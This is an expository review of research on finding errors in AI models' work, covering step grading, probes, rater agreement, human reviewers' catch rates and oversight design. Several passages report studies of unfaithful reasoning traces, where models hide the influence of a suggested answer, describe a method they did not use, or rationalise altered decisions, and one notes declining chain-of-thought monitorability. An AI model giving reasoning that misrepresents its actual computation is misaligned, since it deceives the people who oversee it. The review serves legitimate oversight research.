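Repeated sampling works less well on people because they remember their first answer. Teachers usually change the problem instead. Suppose a pupil writes 52 − 17 = 45, 83 − 46 = 43 and 74 − 31 = 43. Only the last answer is right, but a pupil who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column would get all three. The teacher can test this diagnosis by setting 91 − 58, for which the faulty procedure gives 47 instead of 33.

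Diagnosis of this kind works best on the errors that repeated sampling misses, because a pupil who always follows the same wrong rule produces the clearest pattern of errors. LeGris and colleagues similarly reconstruct rules for grid puzzles, but from a single wrong answer. To look for a pattern in a model's errors, a reviewer could give it ten variations of a problem instead of the same problem ten times. The pattern may be hard to find in the strongest models, which usually failed just one of four versions of a question in *Humanity's First Exam*.

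### Grading each step

A second model can check a worked solution line by line. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) defines the checker's task as either accepting the whole solution or naming the first wrong step. The checker can err by naming a step too late, which lets an error through, or too early, which rejects sound work.

Graders also need a convention for scoring the steps after an error. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test with 200 proofs that leading models wrote for 80 competition problems, counts every step that builds on a mistake as wrong. Many school examiners give credit for correct work that follows from an earlier error. If a solver misreads a number in the second of ten steps, and all the later steps depend on it but are otherwise correct, the solver has nine wrong steps under the strict convention and one under the lenient one. Error rates per step are therefore comparable only if the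 graders used the same convention.

The first step that looks wrong may not be the one that caused the error. A solver might mix up adults and children early on, then take several plausible steps before reaching an impossible answer of 7.5 adults on a bus. The method in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests both whether each step follows from what came before and whether it properly supports what comes next. Where the two results conflict, the method breaks the passage into smaller steps and checks again. It then compares possible sources of the error across the whole solution. Wang and colleagues prove that no checker can always find these conflicts if it only tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones.

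Some wrong answers may not have a single source. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step in a trace mattered. They restarted the model 50 times from each point in the trace and counted how often it reached the same final answer. The importance of step $a$ at point $s$ is then

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the chance of reaching that answer before the step and $Q(s, a)$ is the chance after it. In one trace, two sentences both suggested that there might be an error somewhere in the setup. One made no difference, while the other raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

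When a small Qwen3 model reasoned its way to a wrong answer, the probability of that answer rose gradually in 59% of cases and jumped suddenly in 24%. Labeling one step the "first error" would be misleading in some of the gradual cases, although an early error can also take many steps to have its full effect.

Du and colleagues then tested whether other models could pick out the important steps from the text alone. Capable models beat a simple baseline but fell far short of the best score the data allowed. A model trained for the task came close to that score, but only on solutions with wrong answers. This is fairly good news for error detection, which mainly concerns wrong answers, though the solutions came from small models.

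Model graders agree with human graders on most proofs but can miss errors even when their votes are unanimous. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) compared the two on 600 examples from fields such as topology and probability and found 86% agreement. The grading model voted eight times on each example. When it reported no error in any vote, people still found a substantive error 7.5% of the time. When it reported an error in one of the eight votes, people found a substantive error 30% of the time.

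Some apparent grading errors come from the marking scale. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a proof passed only if three model judges all passed it. The result differed from the human grader's decision on 121 of 1,000 proofs, with 45 false passes and 76 false fails. In 32 of the false passes, the human grader had given 4 or 5 points, but the model judges could award only 0, 1, 6 or 7. A judge that rated such a proof mostly right had to round its score up to a pass.

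Steps that depend on earlier ones seem to be a particular source of disagreement between human and model graders. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared graders on students' proofs. Graduate and undergraduate assistants gave the same quality rating 87% of the time, while the graduate assistants and a model agreed 67% of the time. On one late part that built on earlier ones, the two groups of assistants agreed 93% of the time, but each agreed with the model only 33% of the time. The model often found a real mistake but graded it more severely than the assistants did, so low agreement doesn't mean that it overlooked errors.

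A second model can't correct an error that it would make itself. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But in *Humanity's First Exam*, different models often failed the same version of a question. A model from another family is probably a better checker, but it won't catch every error. The spreadsheet studies found that human checkers also tend to miss the same errors as one another.

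### What a trace reveals about the computation

Grading the steps in a trace tests whether they form a valid argument. A reader who uses the trace to explain an error needs it to be faithful, meaning it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Grading the steps doesn't test this, because a valid argument may have had nothing to do with the answer and a faithful trace may contain mistakes.

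Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, tested the validity of reasoning traces on artificial school mathematics problems. They knew which quantities each step should use, so a program could check the inputs as well as the arithmetic. In one problem, a salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. Because both numbers are 21, a trace that used the number of manatees in place of the number of glands per manatee would still produce the right total, and only the check on inputs would catch the error.

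The model was very small and was trained only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. On problems within that limit, almost every right answer came with a valid trace. On the hardest problems, which needed more operations than any in training, 31.6% of right answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of these invalid traces passed the checks on form and arithmetic and failed only because they used the wrong quantities.

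Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on traces that belonged to other problems. It answered 82% of ordinary test problems correctly, though none of its traces were valid. It succeeded mostly on short problems, and its accuracy fell to about 20% on problems with 15 operations. The model was much smaller than any commercial one, but the results show that a model can reach right answers while writing text that doesn't derive them.

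Faithfulness is harder to test because nobody has a complete record of a large model's computation to compare with its trace. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, review three ways in which traces depart from it:

- **Rationalising an outside influence.** Experimenters put a suggested answer in the prompt and see whether the model switches to it. In one experiment from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.
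- **Correcting an error silently.** A trace gives the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without comment. An attentive reader can spot this from the text alone.
- **Taking a hidden shortcut.** Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a memorised table of approximate sums, but described carrying digits as children learn to do at school. The description looks perfectly sound, so only an examination of the model's internal activity can expose the difference.

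Barez and colleagues note other researchers' warning that tests with suggested answers can exaggerate the problem. They don't require a trace to describe every internal operation, only to include the factors that mattered and describe correctly how those factors led to the answer.

Explanations of chess moves are a useful test because the moves are easy to check. Parfenova removed the names of moves from GPT-4.1-mini's explanations and asked other models to work out which move each explanation described. Given only the position, Llama-3.3-70B identified 4.7% of the moves. Adding the edited explanation raised this to 7.3%, a difference small enough to be chance, while adding the original explanation raised it to 68%. Most of the useful information was therefore the name of the move. The original explanations helped Llama much less in finding the correct move, which it identified 11% of the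 time. Such explanations are useful for learning which move the model chose, but a poor guide to whether the move was good.

Traces can still be worth reading. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that a monitor with access to the trace detects far more than one with access only to a model's actions and outputs, and that longer traces make monitoring easier. That research mainly concerns misbehaviour, so it doesn't show how well a monitor would find a calculation error. The advantage may also shrink in newer models, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra's reasoning as less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

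Questioning people about their reasons has a similar weakness. Studdiford and Lupyan's participants, for example, wrote explanations defending their wrong answers. A good examiner may also ask what the person would have done if one figure had been different, but the person has to imagine the answer while remembering the original one. An experimenter can change the figure and rerun the model with no memory of the first attempt, so a model's account is easier to test than a person's.

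### Probing internal activity

Researchers can also train a probe to detect errors from a model's internal activity. They collect answers they know to be right or wrong, record the activity as the model processes each one, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. The probe then gives each new answer an error score.

Probes detect some errors that repeated sampling can't. On the science questions in Tan and colleagues' study, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 on Llama-3.1-8B's varying errors and 0.79 on its self-consistent ones. The measure of disagreement reached only 0.46 on the self-consistent errors. When the researchers trained the probe on one set of questions and tested it on another, its AUROC on the self-consistent errors fell to 0.73. So in the model's internal activity, an error it makes every time looks more like a right answer than a varying error does.

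Tan and colleagues gave Llama's answer to a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, trained a probe on Qwen's activations, and combined the two models' scores. This raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. The improvement is consistent with the two model families having few errors in common.

Probes can also show when a model settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Goodfire found that models settled early mostly on easy recall questions, while their reasoning on difficult multi-step questions looked more genuine. Models backtracked almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large change in the model's leaning towards an answer, so backtracking is probably more than a habit of style.

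*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examined models' decisions to use a software tool. A probe could sometimes detect the decision before the model had written any reasoning. When the experimenters altered the activity linked to the decision, between 7% and 79% of decisions flipped, depending on the model and the test. The model then often justified the new choice in its trace, so the trace would have been a poor guide to why the model had made that choice.

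Probes require access to a model's internal activity, which users of commercial models usually don't have. They also give a score without an explanation, so someone still has to find the error. The nearest human equivalent is recording the electrical error signal described earlier, which takes electrodes and a laboratory.

### Why raters disagree about causes

Finding an error is easier than agreeing on why it happened. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) asked native speakers of eleven languages to judge whether models' answers to translated school mathematics problems were right and, if an answer was wrong, whether the model had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 5, had already assessed the same answers.

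Beesetty measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each labeled cases at random but kept their own overall rates of yes and no. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

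In the first round, the model judge and the human reviewers agreed about the label on 72 of 142 wrong answers, or 50.7%. The judge applied it to 66.2% of them and the reviewers to 36.6%. Two raters with those rates would agree 45.7% of the time by chance, since (0.662 × 0.366) + (0.338 × 0.634) = 0.457. Kappa is therefore (0.507 − 0.457)/(1 − 0.457), or about 0.09. The judge and the reviewers agreed much more closely on whether the answers were right, with a kappa of 0.932.

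This could have meant the label was too vague for anyone to use, so Beesetty had a second set of native speakers rate the same wrong answers. On the 121 cases where both people gave a definite verdict, they agreed 83.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.659, which is conventionally considered moderate to substantial agreement. Neither set of people had a kappa above 0.094 with the model judge.

The model judge's low agreement with people came mostly from its instructions, not from an inability to judge why other models fail. When Beesetty gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same instructions as the human reviewers, its kappa with the second set of people rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the 106 cases where it gave a definite verdict. The original prompt had used a broader definition and no example, and had asked the judge to look for several types of failure at once. The two sets of people may also have agreed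 partly because both had seen the same example.

Even a consistent judge can produce misleading totals if the categories overlap. Half of the failures in Beesetty's full data showed evidence of more than one type, and the software assigned each of these to the first matching type it tested. The share of failures labeled "noticed and dropped" ranged from 26% to 76% depending on the order of the tests. Swapping two tests changed the most common type of failure in 11 of the 12 models.

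Some of the apparent reasoning failures came from errors in the questions. One problem mentioned puppies "with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots. The official answer was 89%, while the translated text supported 11%. Across 32 answers to the two versions of this problem, the model judge marked the "noticed and dropped" failure 27 times, while the two groups of people marked it 4 and 8 times. One reviewer realized without prompting that the spots were missing.

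*GTBench* (2026), which tests models on graph theory, gives a more favourable picture of model judges. On proofs from models that had reasoned step by step, agreement between two experts had a kappa of only 0.48, while the model judge's agreement with them was 0.64 for one and 0.55 for the other. Yet on some topics the judge and the experts named different main causes of failure. On one topic, the experts named invented facts as the main cause, while the judge named use of the wrong algorithm.

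A published catalogue of reasoning failures can be a good list of what can go wrong even if raters often disagree about individual cases. But its percentages need stronger support, especially when a study uses them to claim that models fail differently from each other or from people. The same caution applies to LeGris and colleagues' percentages for types of error on grid puzzles.

Beesetty recommends changing the order of the tests, reporting how often categories overlap, having people label a sample independently, and tracing any consistent disagreement to particular questions. Researchers can skip much of this work when a program can assign a catalogue's categories, such as illegal moves or unfinished plans.

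## How well people catch a model's errors

When no program can check a model's answer, the last check is often a person reading it. In several recent experiments, reviewers missed about half the errors or more, and they were nearly as confident when they missed one as when they caught it. Advice from a model tends to pull people towards its answers, whether those are right or wrong. Reviewers can still do better with advice than without it, mainly when the model is usually right and its claims are easy to check.

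### Plenty of checking, few errors found

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed 36 programmers who each oversaw a coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent wrote the code, and the participant could read it, run it, edit it or question the agent before handing it over. The code had to pass some automatic checks. The instructions said these covered only basic functionality. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks and visibly failed the checks in another two. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, meaning an error that the checks didn't catch.

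Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Most of the misses happened despite extra checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did something beyond the required checks, such as running the code on an example or asking the agent to review its own work. But only 40 cases included a test of a specific task requirement, and only 35 produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of those 35, the participant saw the evidence but didn't realise what it meant.

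One task shows why general checking often fails. The code had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing it with a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal the defect, but testing it with a charge of 20 and a refund of 20 would, because the code would return 20 instead of zero.

Participants fixed 75% of the defects in that task but only 8% in the hardest one, so an overall catch rate depends heavily on which errors the experimenters plant. The catch rate also rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions turned out. They checked about as often as before but were better at recognising the defect. Practice and the warning that something had gone wrong may each explain some of this improvement.

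Reviewers had similar trouble with much smaller pieces of code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, short tests that state what must be true of a function's output. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions, half of which were wrong. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones.

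In the most lopsided case, the function listed each number that two lists had in common once. The wrong assertion kept duplicates from the first list, so it would reject a correct result whenever a shared number appeared twice in that list. Of the programmers who saw this assertion, 10% noticed the problem, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion for the same function accepted it.

These rates are not obviously worse than those for people checking other people's work. In Panko's research, inspectors who worked alone on spreadsheets and software also missed a large share of errors. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but the findings give little reason to think that model errors are uniquely hard to see.

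### Reviewers' own confidence

People reviewing a model's work can be about as confident when they are wrong as when they are right, although this failing is popularly attributed to models. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants failed to fix 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for solutions where the participant had fixed the defect and 4.12 for those where it remained. Kaufman and Murali found that programmers' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. In the older experiments reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who had help checking claims averaged more than 60% confidence in their wrong judgements.

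Reviewers' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative. In *Looks Fine to Me*, sixteen of the programmers fixed one silent defect and missed the other. They rated their checking almost a point higher, on a five-point scale, for the defect they fixed. The ratings were useful only for comparing tasks done by the same person, because people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others.

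Time is harder to interpret. Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when the participant fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't, but the longer figure presumably includes the time spent fixing it. The gap was smaller for Kaufman and Murali's programmers, who had nothing to repair and took an average of 123 seconds to reject a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one. In the 2023 experiments, time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated (0.10). A very quick approval is therefore a reason for some doubt, though a slow approval is only weak evidence that the work is correct.

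### How an average can hide two opposite effects

Advice from a model can make reviewers much worse at catching that model's errors while leaving their overall accuracy almost unchanged. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Some questions were about whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task, while others were factual or logical puzzles. At least three people answered each question under each condition, and their most common answer was the group's verdict.

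People who worked alone were right 62.5% of the time. Those who saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order and each with a short rationale, were right 61.7% of the time, so the advice appears harmless by this measure.

The picture changes after sorting the questions by whether Sonnet got them right when it answered alone. On the questions it got wrong, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% without advice to 20.6% with it. On the questions it got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points. If the model is right on a share $a$ of the questions, and people are right on a share $q_1$ of those and $q_0$ of the rest, their overall accuracy is

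$$a\,q_1 + (1 - a)\,q_0$$

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, so the reported rates work out as follows for every 1,000 questions.

| Right group verdicts | Sonnet right (653 questions) | Sonnet wrong (347 questions) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| With advice | 546 | 71 | 617 |

The advice added 48 right verdicts where Sonnet was right. Where Sonnet was wrong, it removed 56, a drop of 44%. The net loss was only eight, but the drop matters more than the gain to someone who uses people to check a model, because Sonnet's right answers would have been fine without a reviewer.

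In a second kind of assistance, Gemini 3 Flash split each question into parts, filled in the ones it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions that Gemini got wrong when answering alone again fell, from 36.2% to 21.8%.

Splitting a problem could also mislead people even when the model's final answer was correct. One question asked for a Danish film director born a set number of years after two other people. Gemini answered it correctly, but the three assisted raters saw only its partial answers. Each started from a different partial answer and chose a different wrong director.

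Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random, so some of the differences in these comparisons may reflect who took part. The "Sonnet wrong" label is based on the answer Sonnet gave separately, which was not always the advice people saw. On some factual questions, Sonnet could search the web when answering alone but not when advising.

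More direct evidence comes from cases where the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another answer on the list was right. Among people who chose an answer from the list, only 11% picked the right one on the deception questions, and 16% did so when judging which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. They couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so they weren't deferring to it. Sonnet's rationale for the wrong answer may have persuaded them, or they may have leaned towards the same wrong answer as Sonnet anyway.

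### Advice that was wrong by design

Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reported that access to AI advice cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%.

The figures come from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which describes five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The experimenters chose these details because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. In four of the experiments, they showed participants wrong answers recorded earlier from the model as advice.

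The news report's three comparisons also come from different sets of participants. The fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% is the largest of the five results. In the other experiments, when no money was at stake, participants answered "I don't know" 17% to 36% of the time without advice and 1% to 6% of the time with it. The accuracy figures pool results from participants with no money at stake, and only one experiment measured confidence.

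Following wrong advice was bound to lower accuracy, but people with access to advice also got fewer questions right in total, even though they answered more. The advice must therefore have replaced some correct answers, as well as supplying answers to questions people would otherwise have left blank. Paying people 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one helped a little. Accuracy among people with access to advice rose from roughly 10% to 16%, and they asked for advice less often when they had the choice.

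This is good evidence that people will give up "I don't know" for a plausible answer, but it doesn't show how much harm ordinary advice does. If a model is right 95% of the time, adopting its answer is usually more sensible than declining to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested advice that is usually correct. Their questions also asked for single facts, so the experiments didn't test whether people can find a bad step in a long argument.

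### Why the court reviewers did better

Reviewers did much better in an experiment on default judgments, court rulings for a plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without an AI assistant. Each student reviewed 12 debt-collection cases against seven legal requirements, such as the time limit for suing. For each part of a requirement, the assistant gave a recommendation and quoted supporting passages from the case file.

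Assisted students were right about 94% of the time, compared with 88% for unassisted students, and took 26% less time per requirement. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted a few wrong recommendations on points that unassisted students had judged correctly, so the advice both helped and hurt here too. But there were few defects to find. Only six of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect in the record of who had owned the debt, and each group caught half of them.

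Much of the difference in overall results could come from how often the assistant was right. The court assistant's accuracy averaged about 93%, compared with Sonnet's 65% and almost zero for the film advice. Suppose advice always had the same effect as in the study by Shi and colleagues, adding 7.3 points where the model is right and subtracting 16.1 where it is wrong. If the model were right 93% of the time, average accuracy would rise by 0.93 × 7.3 − 0.07 × 16.1, or about 5.7 points. The law students' actual gain was 5.3 points. By the same calculation, advice would lower the average if the model were right less than about 69% of the time. The close match is partly luck, since the tasks were so different, but the calculation shows that advice can improve the average even if reviewers are no better at resisting its errors.

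The students may have caught most of the assistant's mistakes because they could open the page behind a quotation and compare the two, which is much easier than searching a 55-page file. They also had a list of requirements, whereas the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* had to work out for themselves which test would expose a defect. The assistant's accuracy doesn't explain the result, but the court experiment did not vary citations, checklists and training separately, so it can't show how much each one helped.

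Other experiments partly support the idea that evidence matters. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites one in which access to sources may have helped people identify wrong answers, and another in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support. The court assistant avoided one form of this problem by keeping only quotations that its software could find in the file.

People who can't check a model's answer do little better than guess when judging whether it is right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates a model's answers to university-entrance problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were too hard for most of them. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the question and answer judged 54% correctly, and those who also saw the model's reasoning trace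 judged 60% correctly.

Seeing the trace raised the share of right answers people accepted from 61% to 76%. Palod and colleagues' figures imply that acceptance of wrong answers barely changed, from about 53% to 55%, although they conclude that traces make people accept answers regardless of correctness. A one-sided explanation written afterwards raised acceptance of wrong answers to about 58%. With only 25 people in each condition, differences of a few points could easily be chance.

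### Cues learned from people

People often judge one another's work by how it sounds. They tend to take a fluent explanation as a sign of understanding, hesitation as a sign of trouble, and visible effort as a sign of care. Fluency is less informative in models. Li and colleagues compared models' failed and successful reasoning traces and found that the failed ones read almost as coherently. A reviewer who checks less carefully when an explanation reads well is therefore relying on a sign that is more reliable in people.

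In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues had 800 people each read a model's explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text. Some explanations contained a planted error, and the experimenters varied how certain the explanations sounded. Confident wording, such as "clearly" or "without doubt", cut the odds that a reader reported an error by nearly 40% compared with neutral wording. It hardly changed readers' agreement with the judgement or their stated trust in the system, so asking about trust alone would not have revealed the effect.

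Readers were worst at noticing errors that didn't disturb the flow of the text. They reported an error in 69% of explanations with a planted contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of sound explanations, so some of the apparent catches were probably false alarms. Panko's spreadsheet builders were just as prone to overlook omissions in their own work.

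*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth, 2024) reports that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Length is the closest these experiments came to measuring apparent effort. Kaufman and Murali found that programmers' confidence also rose, from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5, when an assertion had a comment that described only part of it. The programmers judged 54% of these assertions correctly, compared with 63% of those without a comment, though that difference may be due to chance.

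The argument about hesitation is mostly inference. A finished answer shows none of the pauses a person might make while working, and a reviewer could mistake their absence for ease. The experiments above varied wording and length but did not test how reviewers respond to a delay. If reviewers do treat slowness as a sign of care, the grid-puzzle results suggest they would often be wrong about reasoning models, whose failed attempts tended to be longer than their successful ones.

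The idea that reviewers bring these habits from their dealings with people is also an inference. Testing it would require showing the same text to two groups, telling one that a person wrote it and the other that a model did. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people usually give others' advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards it, whereas participants in their study readily adopted the model's answers. But the study did not include a human adviser for comparison. Many participants probably had no firm opinion about the colour of a cartoon turtle, and they might have accepted a stranger's answer just as readily.

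## Designing human oversight around these differences

People who oversee a model can rarely read everything it produces, and they will miss some errors in what they do read. They can still choose which answers to check, what form the model's work should take, when to interrupt a long task and whether to see the model's answer before reaching their own. Researchers have tested some of these choices far more thoroughly than others.

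### Spending a limited number of checks

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers have time to check 100. If they choose at random, they will see five errors on average. Now suppose a warning signal, such as trace length, ranks the answers by risk, and the 100 riskiest contain 40% of the errors. Reviewers who check those answers will see 20 errors. If they catch and correct 60% of them, 38 of the original 50 errors will remain.

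Eight of those 38 got past the reviewer, and the other 30 are in answers that nobody read. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give a formula for the error rate among the unread answers:

$$\varrho = \pi_0\,\frac{1 - R}{1 - b}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the share of all answers that are wrong, $b$ is the share that people check, and $R$ is the share of errors those checks reach. In the example, the result is 0.05 × 0.6/0.9, or 3.3%. Even with a perfect reviewer, 3.3% of the unread answers would be wrong, compared with 5% of all answers before review.

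The number of errors removed is 50 × $R$ × the reviewer's catch rate, so improving either the signal or the reviewer by a quarter would remove three more errors. But the flagged tenth also contains 80 right answers. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study rejected about a quarter of the correct assertions, and at that rate the reviewer would raise 21 false alarms while catching 12 errors. Each false alarm takes time to recheck and can introduce a new error if nobody rechecks it.

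A team choosing a signal to flag answers for review should compare signals at the number of answers it can check. Gulati and Wunder prove that AUROC reflects the share of errors caught, averaged over every possible number of checks, including numbers far larger than most teams can manage. They compared a model's own verdict on its answers with a probe of its internal activity. In one test, the difference in AUROC was too small to establish which was better, yet when 5% of answers were reviewed, the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. Across three small open models and two mathematics tests, the probe's advantage at that 5% level ranged from 1.3 to 22.5 points. The probe got worse when they trained it on one test and used it on the other, so a team would need newly marked answers for each kind of task.

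Reviewers should still check some answers at random. A team that reads only flagged answers will miss the 30 errors outside the flagged tenth, and it may not notice if a model update makes the signal useless.

| How the team spends 100 checks | Errors reached | Errors removed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | 5 | 3 | 47 |
| All on the flagged tenth | 20 | 12 | 38 |
| 80 on the flagged tenth, 20 at random on the rest | 16.7 | 10 | 40 |

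*Expected values with a 60% catch rate. The last row assumes that errors are spread evenly through the flagged tenth.*

Moving 20 checks to unflagged answers means about two fewer corrections. In a single batch, those 20 checks will usually find nothing. Over ten batches, they should cover about seven errors, and the reviewer would recognise about four of them. This is enough to show that the unflagged answers contain errors, but the count will be too low because the reviewer misses some.

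If the main aim is to estimate accuracy, reviewers may have to check mostly answers that look safe. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compares ways of dividing an audit among levels of stated confidence. Checking the same number of answers at every level works poorly when most answers fall into one or two levels, and dividing the checks in proportion to the number of answers at each level gives a stronger guarantee. GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in nearly all its answers in Sánchez's study, so a proportional audit of it would mostly check high-confidence answers.

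*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the priority for checking an answer should depend on the harm an error could do, the resources the check requires and whether the reviewer can do anything about the error, as well as the chance of an error. In its test with 20% of answers under review, ranking answers by all these factors and ranking them by chance of error alone performed almost equally on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. The fuller ranking did better on another measure, but that result depends on the test's assumptions about which errors a reviewer can act on.

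### Passing uncertain cases to a person

In a system with deferral, the model answers some cases and passes the rest to a person. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest rule, which is to defer every case in which the model's confidence is below a threshold. A higher threshold gives people more work and, if the confidence is informative, leaves fewer errors among the cases the model answers.

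In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) used trace length instead of confidence to decide which problems to defer to humans. They ran three reasoning models on 500 hard mathematics problems and deferred those with the longest traces. With 7.5% of problems deferred, Qwen3 235B's error rate on the rest fell from 2.8% to under 1%. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 5.8% to about 3% with 20% deferred. OpenAI's o3 didn't improve, so a team has to test the rule on its own model before relying on it.

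These results assume a person who answers every deferred problem instantly and correctly. Judging by the figures, Qwen3 got about 14 of the 500 problems wrong, including nine or ten of the roughly 38 it deferred. If the person got more than about a quarter of the deferred problems wrong, the system would make more errors than the model alone. That could easily happen with problems this hard. Zellinger and Thomson warn that people may do worst on the problems that are hard for models, and they recommend choosing experts by their performance on those problems.

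*READY or Not* (2026) also makes this point about company software, arguing that a deferral rate doesn't show what happens to the deferred cases, so an evaluation has to include the people who handle them. Deferring too many cases can lower accuracy, as it did when *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) tested deferral from a small model to a second model. The small model's error rate was 7.3% over all 1,218 answers and 2.6% over the 80% in which it was most confident, so its confidence was a good indicator of errors. But the second model was less accurate overall. Passing it the least confident 10% of cases raised combined accuracy slightly, from 92.7% to 93.4%, while passing it half of the cases lowered accuracy to 87.7%.

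Delay is the other drawback. DeepSeek-R1 took about 90 seconds per problem, so Zellinger and Thomson put a faster model, Llama 3.1 405B, in front of it. The fast model could answer a problem, pass it to the reasoning model or send it straight to the person, which they call failing fast. When 60% of the problems bypassed the reasoning model, the average delay fell by 37% with DeepSeek-R1 and 38% with Qwen3. Accuracy, averaged over deferral rates from zero to 20%, fell from 96% to 91% with DeepSeek-R1 and from 99% to 93% with Qwen3.

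Calculating from each model's average delay would give a larger saving, 46% for DeepSeek-R1. That estimate is too high because the fast model keeps many of the easy problems, leaving the reasoning model with ones that take it longer. Zellinger and Thomson call this latency drag. Their figures also leave out the person's time. If 10% of problems were deferred and a person spent five minutes on each, that would add an average of 30 seconds per problem, nearly as much as the fast model saved.

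Deferring a model's least confident answers to a person misses the errors it makes confidently. In Sánchez's study, GPT-5.6 Sol was usually sure of its answer when it was wrong, so a confidence threshold would have sent few of its errors to a person. *System Switch* (2026) tested models that made fast decisions in a game and could defer them to a slower reasoning model. For one model, deferring the least confident 30% of decisions raised accuracy from 56% to 75%. Among the models not trained on the game, the two most accurate did no better deferring by confidence than deferring at random.

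In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had more success with JEV, a cheap service that picks the better of two responses. When JEV passed 31% of comparisons to GPT-6 Astra, the pair was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the fee. However, JEV's confidence was less useful when the worse response was more elaborately written. On these comparisons, GPT-6 Astra also had a confidence of 0.9 or more in 25% to 41% of its errors. No confidence threshold will find such errors, so a team has to rely on random checks, programs that test the answer, or a person who has judged the case independently.

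### Asking for work that can be checked

Reviewing a model's work is much easier if the model supplies something that could prove it wrong. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* usually recognised a hidden defect once a test exposed it, but they often failed to find such a test.

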